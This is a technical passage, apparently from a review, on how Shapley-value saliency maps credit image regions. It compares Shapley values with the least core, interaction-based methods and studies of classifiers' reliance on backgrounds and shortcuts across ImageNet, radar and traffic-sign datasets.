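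The more regions there are, the less weight the complete image gets. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so in a 7 by 7 grid, the effect of adding a square to the other 48 has a weight of only 1/49. A square that raises the score by 0.2 when added to any smaller coalition, but lowers it by 5 when added to the other 48, still has a positive Shapley value of about 0.09.

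Nagarajan and colleagues call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score of the chosen class. The predicted label does not have to change, and a distractor for "cat" may be good evidence for "dog". *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a similar effect in a photograph of a washbasin. A ResNet-50 labels one part of the photograph "washbasin" with about 75% confidence, but adding more pixels lowers this to 60%, the same as for the whole photograph. Yet the network also labels the added pixels "washbasin" when they appear alone.

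### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the least core, another method from game theory for dividing the score. The least core selects divisions that give groups of players the least reason to leave and work on their own.

For any coalition, the shortfall is its score minus the total credit of its members. The least core keeps the largest shortfall as small as possible, while all credits still add up to the score of the complete image. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the credit of region *i*, this means solving

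$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every coalition } S$$

In the altered example, two coalitions determine the grass's credit. The grass alone scores 2, so its credit must be at least 2 − ε. The head and body together score 7, so their combined credit must be at least 7 − ε, which leaves at most ε − 0.6 for the grass. Both conditions can hold only if ε is at least 1.3, and at 1.3 the grass gets exactly 0.7.

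The least core doesn't fix the other two credits. The head can have anything from 3.0 to 3.7, and the body gets the rest of the remaining 5.7. One way to choose is the nucleolus, which goes on to minimise the second-largest shortfall, then the third, and so on. It gives the head 3.35 and the body 2.35, with these shortfalls:

| Coalition | Score | Shortfall with Shapley values | Shortfall with the nucleolus |
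|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Body | 2 | 0.03 | −0.35 |
| Grass | 2 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Head and body | 7 | 1.57 | 1.30 |
| Head and grass | 5 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Body and grass | 4 | 1.07 | 0.95 |

With Shapley values, the shortfall is largest for the head and body together, a pair whose score drops when the grass is added. The least core reduces this shortfall by assigning less credit to the grass.

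The same reasoning limits the credit of any region *D*. All the other regions together must get at least their own score minus ε\*, the smallest possible value of ε, so

$$x_D\le v(N)-v(N\setminus D)+\varepsilon^*$$

A region that does great harm in the complete image therefore cannot get much credit from the least core unless ε\* is large. Nagarajan and colleagues use this limit to prove when Shapley values must give a distractor more credit than the least core gives it. They assume that the distractor's average effect never rises as more of the image becomes visible. The grass meets this condition because its average effect falls from 2 to 1.5 to −0.6.

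Still, neither 0.7 nor 0.97 is the true effect of the grass. Hiding only the grass would raise the score by 0.6, yet both methods give it positive credit. The least core is an alternative way of dividing the score, based on a different idea of a good division.

### A red marker on cats and dogs

To test their theory, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on all dog images, 30% of cat images and no bird images. They then divided marked cat images into 8 by 8 patches and measured how the marker changed the cat logit when different sets of other patches were visible.

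The marker raised the cat logit in weak contexts, meaning the fifth of the partial images with the lowest cat scores before its addition. It lowered the logit in strong contexts, the fifth with the highest scores:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect in weak contexts | 0.351 | 0.917 |
| Average effect in strong contexts | −0.373 | −1.331 |
| Shapley value per marker patch | 0.220 | 0.419 |
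| Banzhaf value per marker patch | 0.076 | 0.355 |
| Least-core credit per marker patch | 0.041 | −0.221 |

The marker sometimes helps "cat", although only 23% of marked images show cats if the three classes are equally large. This is possibly because the marker rules out birds, which could raise the logits for both "cat" and "dog" even if the probability of "cat" falls.

The researchers selected 100 images per network in which the marker's effect changed from positive to negative in this way. The credits are averages over the selected images that had patches at least 40% covered by the marker, which were 74 for the first network and 80 for the second. The results therefore show what happens to the credit when the effect reverses, but not how often it reverses.

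Some of the difference between the two methods may also come from the partial images they use. The program calculated the least core from 6,400 random coalitions, most with about half of the patches visible, whereas Shapley values give equal weight to all coalition sizes. The Banzhaf value, which averages a region's marginal contributions equally over all coalitions, also depends mostly on images with about half of the patches visible. For ResNet-50, replacing the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value removes about 80% of the difference from the least core. For ViT-B/16, it removes only about 10%, so the evidence from that network is stronger.

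Nagarajan and colleagues also treated the whole marker as one player and varied the chance that each other patch was visible. As this chance rose from 20% to 80%, the marker's average effect minus its least-core credit fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for ResNet-50 and from 1.742 to −0.093 for ViT-B/16. Giving more weight to nearly complete images can remove the extra credit without using the least core. But putting all the weight on the complete image would mean hiding one region at a time, which misses back-up cues. The researchers warn that such extreme weights can miss a region's real support for the class.

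### Distractors in ordinary photographs

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs in which people have annotated the features that classifiers use. They started with features that most annotators judged separate from the main object, and located them with two other models, Grounding DINO and SAM. They kept a region only if, on average, it raised the class logit in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. The effect also had to have the expected sign in at least 60% of the sampled contexts of each kind. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, all from correctly classified images.

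As controls, they used SAM to outline regions at random places in other images. They kept the regions that clearly affected the class score but did not show the same reversal.

| Network and regions | Average Shapley credit | Average least-core credit | Regions with more Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, controls | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
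| ViT-B/16, distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, controls | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

The controls make it unlikely that Shapley values generally give more credit to compact regions that matter. The least core gives the controls slightly more credit, as expected, because both methods divide the same total and any credit the least core removes from one region goes to others. Nagarajan and colleagues caution that they chose the two groups by different criteria, so the comparison cannot prove that the reversal causes the difference.

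The 82.5% figure isn't an error rate for Shapley maps either. The researchers selected the regions for the pattern that should produce a difference according to their theory, and the least core also gives these regions substantial credit on average. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a strong context lowers the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley credit is 3.60 and its least-core credit is 0.85, so both maps would present it as evidence for the stove.

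The least core has practical problems of its own, as Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, show. In one of their games, four useful players are worth 6, 8, 12 and 14. They earn a bonus of 60 if all four are present without either of two distractors, which otherwise add 5 each. Shapley values give each distractor 3. The least core contains many different answers:

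| Way of choosing from the least core | Useful players | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| First solution the program finds | 6, 8, 12, 44 | 5, −25 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 17.5 each | −10 each |
| Nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10 each |

Someone reading the first solution would think that one distractor helps. The second identifies both distractors but hides all differences among the useful players.

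For images, the program also has to use a sample of coalitions, which may miss the few in which a distractor does harm. In simulated games, Kera and colleagues ranked players from lowest to highest credit and scored how well the ranking identified distractors, from 0 to 1. When they chose the credits with the smallest sum of squares, the score fell from 1.00 with all coalitions to 0.88 with a tenth of them. With Shapley credits, it fell from 0.79 to 0.55. Nagarajan and colleagues used the smallest sum of squares and sampled coalitions for their photographs, so their least-core maps approximate one of many possible solutions.

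### Regions that repeat or complete each other

A map can also mislead when each region's credit is reasonable on its own. The five highest-scoring regions may not be the five that together best support the prediction, because they may all contain the same information.

Whether two regions repeat or complete each other depends on their interaction. If the regions in *S* are already visible, the interaction of regions *i* and *j* is

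$$I_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

It is positive if the two add more together than separately, and negative if they add less, for example because one makes the other redundant.

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, illustrate redundancy with images of four digits, each labelled with the sum of its distinct digits. An image showing 9, 9, 4 and 3 would be labelled 16. If *v* is the sum of the distinct digits visible, each 9 gets a Shapley value of 4.5, and the other two digits get 4 and 3. The nines score highest, but showing both gives only 9 (an interaction of −9), whereas showing one 9 and the 4 gives 13.

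Sumiyasu and colleagues' method, MoXI, is the greedy search described earlier, which adds the patch that raises the class score most at each step. They show that each choice maximises the patch's own effect plus its interaction with the patches already chosen, so MoXI avoids redundant patches.

They tested it with a small vision transformer on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. With only about eight patches (4% of each image) visible, the network classified 90% of the images correctly when MoXI chose the patches and 25% when Shapley values did. MoXI has an advantage because it optimises almost exactly what the test measures. The Shapley values also came from only 200 sampled coalitions, so noise may have affected their ranking. But the gap is large enough to show that a Shapley ranking can be a poor way to find a small set of patches that suffices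 for the prediction.

In one photograph of a duck, MoXI's small set includes patches of the sea, while the top Shapley patches cover only the duck. When MoXI instead searches for the fewest patches whose removal changes the prediction, it selects only patches of the duck. The sea helps the network recognise a duck from a few patches, but hiding parts of the duck makes the network fail even when the sea is visible.

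Many images have several sufficient sets. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found about two per image with no patches in common, and about five if any two sets could share one patch. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) found five separate explanations for one "boat" photograph, some in the water and the sky. A map with one score per region cannot show that either of two sets would be enough. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a user study in which people predicted a network's output when part of an image was hidden. Diagrams of several sufficient sets raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%, but heat maps from two other saliency methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, did not help.

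Greedy search has the opposite weakness, because it can miss regions that are useful only together. When the classifier needs all four quarters of the dog's head, no single quarter raises the score, so the search begins with the body or the grass. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* addresses this with a method called TRACE, which tests random sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the best sets, and favours their regions when drawing new ones. TRACE can therefore find a useful combination of regions that have no effect alone, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

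Even a sufficient set of pixels doesn't determine the label of the complete image. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that a ResNet-50 labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the whole photograph. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph changes the label to a kind of newt.

### Do negative interactions make Shapley values too low?

Nagarajan and colleagues object that Shapley values give some regions too much credit. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, object that they give some too little. They rewrite the Shapley value as the region's effect on its own plus a weighted sum of its interactions:

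$$\phi_i=v(\{i\})+\sum_{j\ne i}\ \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,I_{ij}(T)$$

In the altered dog example, the grass adds 2 on its own, and its interactions with the head and the body subtract 1.03, which leaves 0.97.

If no interaction is negative, Shapley values leave no coalition with a shortfall, so the least core and the Shapley value do not conflict. Chang and colleagues argue that neural networks often break this condition, partly because of redundancy and partly because of saturation, where the score is already so high that more evidence hardly changes it.

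Chang and colleagues give the example of a network that looks for a pattern in two areas of an image and adds the strongest match from each. The match strengths are 1, 1, 1 and 4 in one area and 6, 6, 6 and 7 in the other. The 4 gets a Shapley value of 3.25 and the 7 only 2.5, because the 7 has close substitutes. They consider the 7's value too low. But removing the 7 would reduce the output by only 1, since a 6 would take its place, whereas removing the 4 would reduce it by 3. The Shapley ranking is therefore right for someone who wants to know which match's removal would reduce the output most.

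Their alternative, aggregated positive interactions (API), ignores all negative interactions. It gives the 7 a credit of 7 and the 4 a credit of 4. In the altered dog example, it departs from the Shapley value in the opposite direction from the least core:

| Method | Head | Body | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 2.40 | 1.40 | −0.60 | 3.20 |
| Least core (nucleolus) | 3.35 | 2.35 | 0.70 | 6.40 |
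| Shapley value | 3.47 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 6.40 |
| API | 4.33 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 8.67 |

API does not satisfy the efficiency axiom, so its credits no longer add up to the score. It also doesn't show that the grass lowers the score in the complete photograph. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring negative interactions can be misleading when decreases in the output matter.

On ImageNet photographs divided into 400 patches, a ResNet-50 needed an average of 203 of the patches ranked highest by API to reproduce its original output closely, compared with 282 for estimated Shapley values and 272 for Kernel SHAP. This is some evidence that API concentrates credit on useful patches. However, the program approximates API with gradients, and Kernel SHAP did better in some of the insertion and deletion comparisons.

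### The case for the average

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it was never meant to measure a region's effect on the complete image. Kera and colleagues agree that averaging is natural when someone wants a region's average contribution. They also describe the practical advantages of the least core as "incompletely understood". Even Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe (2025), prominent critics of SHAP, argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping Shapley values but defining the scores differently.

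A region that helps in partial images carries evidence for the class. The grass, for example, is a back-up cue when the dog is half hidden, so its positive credit is a useful warning to an auditor checking for reliance on backgrounds. The least core could even give such an auditor false reassurance, because it assigns the red marker on ResNet-50 a near-zero credit of 0.041, although the marker shifts the cat logit by about 0.35 in either direction.

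This defence is weaker when the partial images are unlike anything the classifier receives in use, an objection Frye and colleagues raise to random baselines. The Shapley value gives all coalitions of three squares on a grey background the same total weight as all coalitions of thirty.

For a single region of interest, an auditor can plot its effect against the class score of the visible context, as Nagarajan and colleagues do. To check a whole map with less computation, the auditor can report two numbers for each region, its effect when everything else is hidden and its effect when everything else is visible. This takes only 100 runs of the classifier for a 7 by 7 grid. In the altered example, the grass's effect changes from 2 when everything else is hidden to −0.6 when everything else is visible, which shows the reversal. A cue with a back-up typically has a high first number and a low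 second one. A quarter of the dog's head that affects the score only when the other three quarters are visible has a first number of zero and a high second one.

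## What happens to the map when the background changes?

If a classifier uses the background, a faithful map should change when the background does. Researchers study this either by keeping the classifier and putting the object in front of a new background, or by keeping the test images and training another classifier on different backgrounds.

When one classifier is given the same image with two different backgrounds, comparing the maps shows how it responds to the change, provided that both maps use the same regions, class and baseline. If the comparison is instead between classifiers on the same test images, any difference between the maps comes from the classifiers or from sampling noise.

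A new background can also change the credit that the object receives. Suppose someone replaces the lawn in the dog photograph with sand, which has no effect on the "dog" logit. The head alone still scores 4, the body 2, and both together 7. The complete photograph still scores 7 too, but the Shapley values for the head, body and background change from 3.67, 2.17 and 1.17 to 4.5, 2.5 and 0. The head and body gain credit because the background no longer duplicates part of their evidence.

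### Accuracy on new backgrounds

A classifier's accuracy can reveal that it depends on backgrounds, without any saliency map. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs. When they covered the object with white, ResNet-18 still chose the right label for 0.89% of the images, and the most accurate of the seven networks listed in detail did so for 5.88%. When they replaced the background with white or a texture, all the networks lost accuracy, but the stronger ones lost less.

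The stronger networks therefore recognise more from the background alone and also depend on it less when the object is visible. The background behaves like a back-up cue for them, and no single measure of "reliance on the background" can capture both effects.

Some classifiers depend on the background much more than others. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studies a classifier built from an image generator. The classifier picks the label that best helps the generator reconstruct the picture from noise. The reconstruction error adds up over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh the object. Removing the background lowered this classifier's accuracy to 81.30%, while the accuracy of OpenCLIP, a more conventional model, stayed about the same at 97.14%.

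### Gradient and activation maps on new backgrounds

Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, kept several classifiers fixed and compared saliency maps for 3,602 ImageNet photographs with different backgrounds. They used Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM, guided backpropagation and FullGrad, which all build maps from gradients or activations. They left out SHAP, whose image maps they consider not smooth enough, so their results are not direct evidence about Shapley values.

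The accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks shows how much the backgrounds mattered. One learned from the full ImageNet collection and the other from ImageNet-9, a smaller version with nine broad classes:

| Background | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| From another image of the same class | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| Black | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| From a random class | 83.8% | 76.2% |
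| From the next class in the list | 82.1% | 72.2% |

For each map, Adhikari and colleagues calculated the share of credit that fell outside the object's outline. With ScoreCAM, this share was above 60% for the network trained on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for the other network. The maps, like the accuracies, therefore indicate that the ImageNet-9 network depends more on backgrounds.

The maps are less informative about individual backgrounds. Among correctly classified images, the background's share of the credit hardly changed with the type of background. It was about 20% higher in misclassified images, but each map explained the label the network predicted, so the increase may come from explaining a different class. If a network labels a dog in front of water as a fish, for example, the map shows the evidence for "fish", which may well be in the water.

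Even when the background was completely black, it received more than 30% of the credit. Backgrounds of noise or a uniform mean colour gave similar results. Adhikari and colleagues blame the saliency methods for assigning importance to content that carries no information. However, they selected only photographs in which the background covered more than 30% of the area, so a map that spread its credit evenly would also give the background more than 30%. The maps may still favour the object, though less strongly than one would hope.

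Some of the misplaced credit may come from scoring positions inside the network. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures a classifier's reliance on the background as the drop in the class score when the background is replaced and the object is left unchanged. It then copies the activations at the background's positions from the altered image into the network's run on the original image. This reproduces most of the drop in early layers but not in later ones, because the background's influence has by then spread to other positions. Information about the object could spread in the same way to positions that correspond to a black background. Grad-CAM and Shap-CAM, which score positions in a late layer, would then wrongly credit the background.

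Region-level Shapley methods hide a region by replacing its pixels in the image itself with a baseline colour. A black background gets exactly zero credit with a black baseline, because hiding it doesn't change the image, but it can receive credit with a grey baseline. Photographs with uniform backgrounds are therefore an easy way to check how the baseline affects the map.

### Shapley values for radar backgrounds

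Researchers studying vehicle recognition in radar images have calculated Shapley values for whole backgrounds. Many use MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicles. Each type often appears at only one site, so the echo from the ground, called clutter, can reveal the type.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divide each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background clutter. Three regions form only eight coalitions, so they can evaluate all of them without sampling. They fill hidden regions with faint random noise because black would barely change the shadow, which is already dark. Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the total absolute credit ranged from 27% to 50%. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the clutter's share was highest, the vehicle got only 27%.

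Li and colleagues randomly rescaled the clutter's brightness so that it no longer differed systematically between classes. This reduced the clutter's share, but the share remained substantial in networks with many parameters, which they think had memorised the clutter's texture.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, combine both designs. They trained six networks normally, then trained them further on images whose clutter they had replaced with noise or a blank area. The additional training penalised differences between a network's internal responses to the original and altered images. Besides calculating Shapley values for the same three regions, they replaced the clutter in the test images with real clutter from elsewhere and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

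| Network | Clutter's Shapley value, before | After | Accuracy lost on new clutter, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 24.0% | 6.0% | 47.6 | 0.9 |
| AM-CNN | 27.8% | 6.5% | 48.9 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 4.7% | 56.7 | 1.1 |
| MVGGNet | 32.8% | 6.7% | 69.7 | −0.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 34.8% | 8.9% | 72.7 | 4.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.0% | 8.6% | 64.8 | 3.7 |

Before the additional training, the clutter's Shapley value and the loss of accuracy ranked the six networks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. After the training, both fell sharply in every network. These results are good evidence that region-level Shapley values can track a real dependence on the background.

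The training might have lowered the clutter's Shapley value partly by making the networks insensitive to blank or noisy fillings. The test with real clutter is more convincing because the networks had not been trained on such replacements. It also shows that a network can depend heavily on clutter that has only a moderate Shapley value. Clutter accounted for only 24% of the Shapley value in AConvNet, but the network lost almost half of its accuracy when the clutter changed.

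The percentages depend on the players and the data. For MVGGNet, Peng et al. and Li et al. both put the clutter's share at about a third. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports 56% for the same type of network, but it uses only two regions, vehicle and clutter, as players and calls the result a rough estimate.

*IRASNet* (2024) keeps its trained networks fixed, changes the clutter in the test images and compares pixel-level SHAP values in the three areas. In all four settings, clutter received less SHAP attribution in the paper's own network, which was trained to suppress clutter, than in two earlier networks.

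More varied data have not solved the problem. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a ConvNeXt-Small on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicles in five scenes. With the vehicles blacked out in both training and testing, the network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But this network never saw a vehicle, so the result shows how much information the backgrounds contain, not how much of it a network trained on intact images uses.

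Testing a classifier on new scenes gives better evidence of which regions it uses. Shaya trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8% with complete images and 30.8% with everything except the vehicle blacked out. The complete images contain all the information in the blacked-out ones, so the network trained on them had probably learned to rely on backgrounds that misled it in the new scenes.

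### The traffic-sign experiment

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) changed the backgrounds in training and kept the test images the same. They rendered six datasets of synthetic traffic signs, each with 82 classes and with 500 training and 600 test images per class.

In three of the datasets, the background is related to the class. A warning about wildlife appears in the countryside, for example, and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the program picks a background at random from the same collection of 70 urban and 70 natural scenes. Each group of three has one dataset with only frontal views, one with moderate variation in camera angle and one with high variation.

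The researchers trained a ConvNeXt-Small, a ConvNeXt-Tiny and a ResNet-50 on each dataset, then computed Kernel SHAP maps for 16,400 test images, all frontal views with class-related backgrounds. Each map used the squares of a 7 by 7 grid as regions, a baseline of zero and 1,000 samples.

To summarise a map, they calculate its pixel ratio, the share of the positive credit that falls within the sign's outline:

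$$\text{pixel ratio}=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{sign}}\max(\phi_p,0)}{\sum_{p}\max(\phi_p,0)}$$

Here $\phi_p$ is the score of the square that contains pixel *p*. A ratio of 1 means that all positive credit lies on the sign. The paper also describes the denominator as the absolute value of all credit in the image, which would give lower ratios. If the sign has 8 units of positive credit and the background has 2 positive and 2 negative units, the ratio is 0.80 by the formula and 0.67 with the absolute value of all credit as the denominator.

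These are the average pixel ratios:

| Training images | ConvNeXt-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, unrelated backgrounds | 0.6589 | 0.6365 | 0.7418 |
| Frontal, class-related backgrounds | 0.6333 | 0.6191 | 0.7312 |
| Moderate variation, unrelated | 0.6536 | 0.6364 | 0.7362 |
| Moderate variation, class-related | 0.6326 | 0.6247 | 0.7303 |
| High variation, unrelated | 0.6437 | 0.6426 | 0.7374 |
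| High variation, class-related | 0.6387 | 0.6288 | 0.7405 |

In eight of the nine comparisons, training on class-related backgrounds moved credit from the sign to the background, as one would expect from a faithful map. The exception is ResNet-50 with high camera variation. But the changes are small. The largest was for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views, where the background's share of the positive credit rose from 34.1% to 36.7%.

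Sielemann and colleagues consider the trend significant because the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.0035. These intervals measure only the variation between images. The pixel ratios come from one training run per network and dataset, so the intervals leave out any variation between networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. The agreement across eight comparisons is therefore better evidence for the trend than the narrow intervals.

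Sielemann and colleagues' conclusion that larger networks attend more to the background is doubtful, because ConvNeXt-Small has a higher pixel ratio than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny in all six rows. They also expected more camera variation to increase the background's credit, but the results gave little support for this.

They repeated the measurements with Grad-CAM. Class-related backgrounds again lowered the pixel ratio in seven of nine cases, by as much as 0.128 for ConvNeXt-Tiny with frontal views. But for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views, the ratio rose from 0.547 to 0.587 with Grad-CAM, whereas it fell with Kernel SHAP. The two methods therefore point to different networks as the one that relies more on the background. The size of the ratios also differs between methods. For ResNet-50, they are about 0.92 with Grad-CAM and 0.74 with Kernel SHAP.

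### Squares on the edge of the sign

Each square measures 32 by 32 pixels, and many squares contain both sign and background. The map spreads a square's score evenly over its pixels, so some of the score falls on the background even if the classifier uses only the sign. A pixel ratio of 0.66 therefore does not mean that a third of the evidence lies in the background.

Suppose a square sign measures 128 by 128 pixels, and a classifier uses every pixel of it equally and ignores the background. If the sign lines up with the grid, it fills 16 squares and the pixel ratio is 1. If the sign moves 16 pixels across and 16 down, it fills 9 squares, half of each of 12 others and a quarter of each of 4 more. The ratio falls to 0.77, although the classifier still uses only the sign.

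All the networks classify the same test images, so the position of the grid alone cannot produce a difference between them. But it can make a shift of credit within the sign look like a shift to the background. If one network relies on the centre of the sign and another on the red rim, the second will have a lower ratio because more of its credit falls on squares that cross the sign's edge.

Smaller squares should reduce this problem and raise the ratio, but the ratio fell when Sielemann and colleagues used 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 grids to compare signs of different shapes. Rectangular signs still had the highest ratios and triangular ones the lowest, so coarse squares do not seem to explain that order.

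Sampling noise is one possible reason for the fall. The pixel ratio ignores negative scores, so random errors in the background do not cancel out. Suppose 9 squares on the sign score 0.5 each and 40 background squares have true scores of zero. If the background estimates have a standard error of 0.05, their positive errors add up to about 0.8 on average, which lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.85. A finer grid has more background squares, and the errors grow if the number of samples stays the same. Recomputing the maps with more samples would show how much of the background's credit is noise.

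### Why credit for the background need not indicate a fault

A classifier may need the background to detect the object's shape. A triangular sign looks triangular only because its surroundings differ from it, so hiding the area just outside its edge can lower the class score even if the scenery is irrelevant.

To test this, Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on 25 classes of a single shape, with moderate camera variation. Shape then no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The pixel ratios rose compared with those of the networks trained on all 82 classes:

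| Shape | ConvNeXt-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.042 | +0.033 | +0.027 |
| Triangular | +0.074 | +0.080 | +0.064 |
| Rectangular | +0.030 | +0.030 | +0.048 |

Even the smallest of these increases is larger than the largest effect of class-related backgrounds. An auditor who saw only the pixel ratios might therefore mistake a network that uses outlines for one that relies on the background. Shape is a plausible explanation, but the single-shape networks also had fewer classes to distinguish. Training on 25 classes of mixed shapes would separate the effect of shape from that of the number of classes.

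The background can also be useful evidence. These are the accuracies of ConvNeXt-Small, averaged over three training runs, first on test images with unrelated backgrounds and then on test images with class-related ones:

| Training backgrounds | Frontal | Moderate variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 99.83% / 99.88% | 99.84% / 99.84% | 99.38% / 99.34% |
| Class-related | 99.80% / 99.89% | 99.81% / 99.85% | 99.30% / 99.35% |

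All three types of network did better on test images with class-related backgrounds when they had been trained on such backgrounds. If real signs appear in the same kinds of places, a network that uses the background will do slightly better in traffic. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that whether attention to the background is desirable depends on the intended use.

The differences in accuracy are tiny, though. With frontal views, ConvNeXt-Small has an advantage of 0.01 percentage points on class-related backgrounds, or about five of the 49,200 test images, and a disadvantage of 0.03 points on unrelated backgrounds, or about 15 images. The signs are so easy to recognise that the background rarely decides the label. It could matter more with fog, glare or partly covered signs, where the network might use the background as its main evidence rather than as a back-up.

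### Finding background reliance across many images

An auditor cannot inspect thousands of saliency maps by eye. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, summarise them in Segment Attribution Tables. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each image, such as "person", "rock" or "sea". The method averages the saliency over the pixels of each part, takes the absolute value, and then combines the results for parts with the same name across images. Because it groups parts by name rather than position, it can find a cue that appears in a different place in every photograph.

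Hinns and Martens used a method that accepts SHAP maps, but their main experiments used deep Taylor decomposition and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation instead. To test the effect of backgrounds, they trained one network on photographs of six actions, each shown mostly in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. They trained another on a mixture that also included different settings. In the second network, the person gained importance for all three actions they examined, while rock, water and sea generally lost importance. The person still ranked first in only one of the six resulting tables. The second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, so the new backgrounds may not account for the whole change.

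Averaging saliency over pixels can hide the importance of a large background. It would make the grass in the dog photograph look almost irrelevant, just as dividing a Shapley value by a region's area would. The tables also record each part's total saliency, which an auditor looking for background reliance should check. Positive and negative scores within a part can cancel, so a low average does not show that the classifier ignores that part. These averages also cannot show a reversal between contexts like that of the red marker Nagarajan and colleagues planted.

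OSCAR (ordinal scoring correlations for attribution representations), which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compares three networks. The first is the one under audit. The second learns the same task from more balanced data, and the third learns to predict the suspected shortcut. For each network, OSCAR ranks the regions in every map and takes each region's median rank across images. It then measures how far the audited network's ranking resembles that of the shortcut network beyond what the balanced network explains:

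$$\rho_{AS\cdot B}=\frac{\rho_{AS}-\rho_{AB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}}$$

The letters *A*, *S* and *B* stand for the audited, shortcut and balanced networks, and each $\rho$ on the right is the correlation between two rankings. If $\rho_{AS}$ is 0.8, $\rho_{AB}$ is 0.6 and $\rho_{SB}$ is 0.5, the result is 0.72. If $\rho_{AS}$ were 0.3, the result would be zero, because the balanced network's ranking would account for all of the resemblance between the other two.

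Achara and colleagues mainly use Grad-CAM maps, with layer-wise relevance propagation as an alternative. The shortcuts they study are features related to sex or gender in faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, not scenery. In one experiment, almost all blond people in the training photographs were women and almost all the other people were men. The correlation for a ResNet-50 was 0.96, and it fell as the researchers added more exceptions to the training data.

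They also changed how much weight the network gave to the regions OSCAR identified. For the ResNet-50 trained on faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%, while randomly rearranged weights left it at 21% on average. For chest X-rays, the same network improved only from 26% to 30%, and another network got slightly worse. The regions OSCAR finds can therefore matter to the classifier, but changing their weight does not always improve accuracy in the worst-performing group.

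To check whether a classifier relies on the background, an auditor could train the third network to recognise the type of background and use Shapley maps in place of Grad-CAM. However, OSCAR compares regions by position, so the images must be roughly aligned. This works for cropped faces and X-rays but not for holiday photographs, where a dog may appear anywhere in the image.

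## What happens to the map when styling or texture changes?

A Shapley-based map can't show whether a classifier responds to the colour, the texture or the outline of a region, because hiding the region removes all three at once.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and a grid cuts the cat into quarters. One classifier recognises cats by their fur, and any quarter contains enough of it. Another recognises only the complete outline. Neither uses the background. The "cat" logit then depends on how many quarters are visible:

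| Visible quarters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Shapley value of each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses fur | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Classifier that uses the outline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

The two maps are identical. But replacing the cat's texture with elephant skin would lower the first classifier's "cat" logit to 0 and leave the second's at 6.

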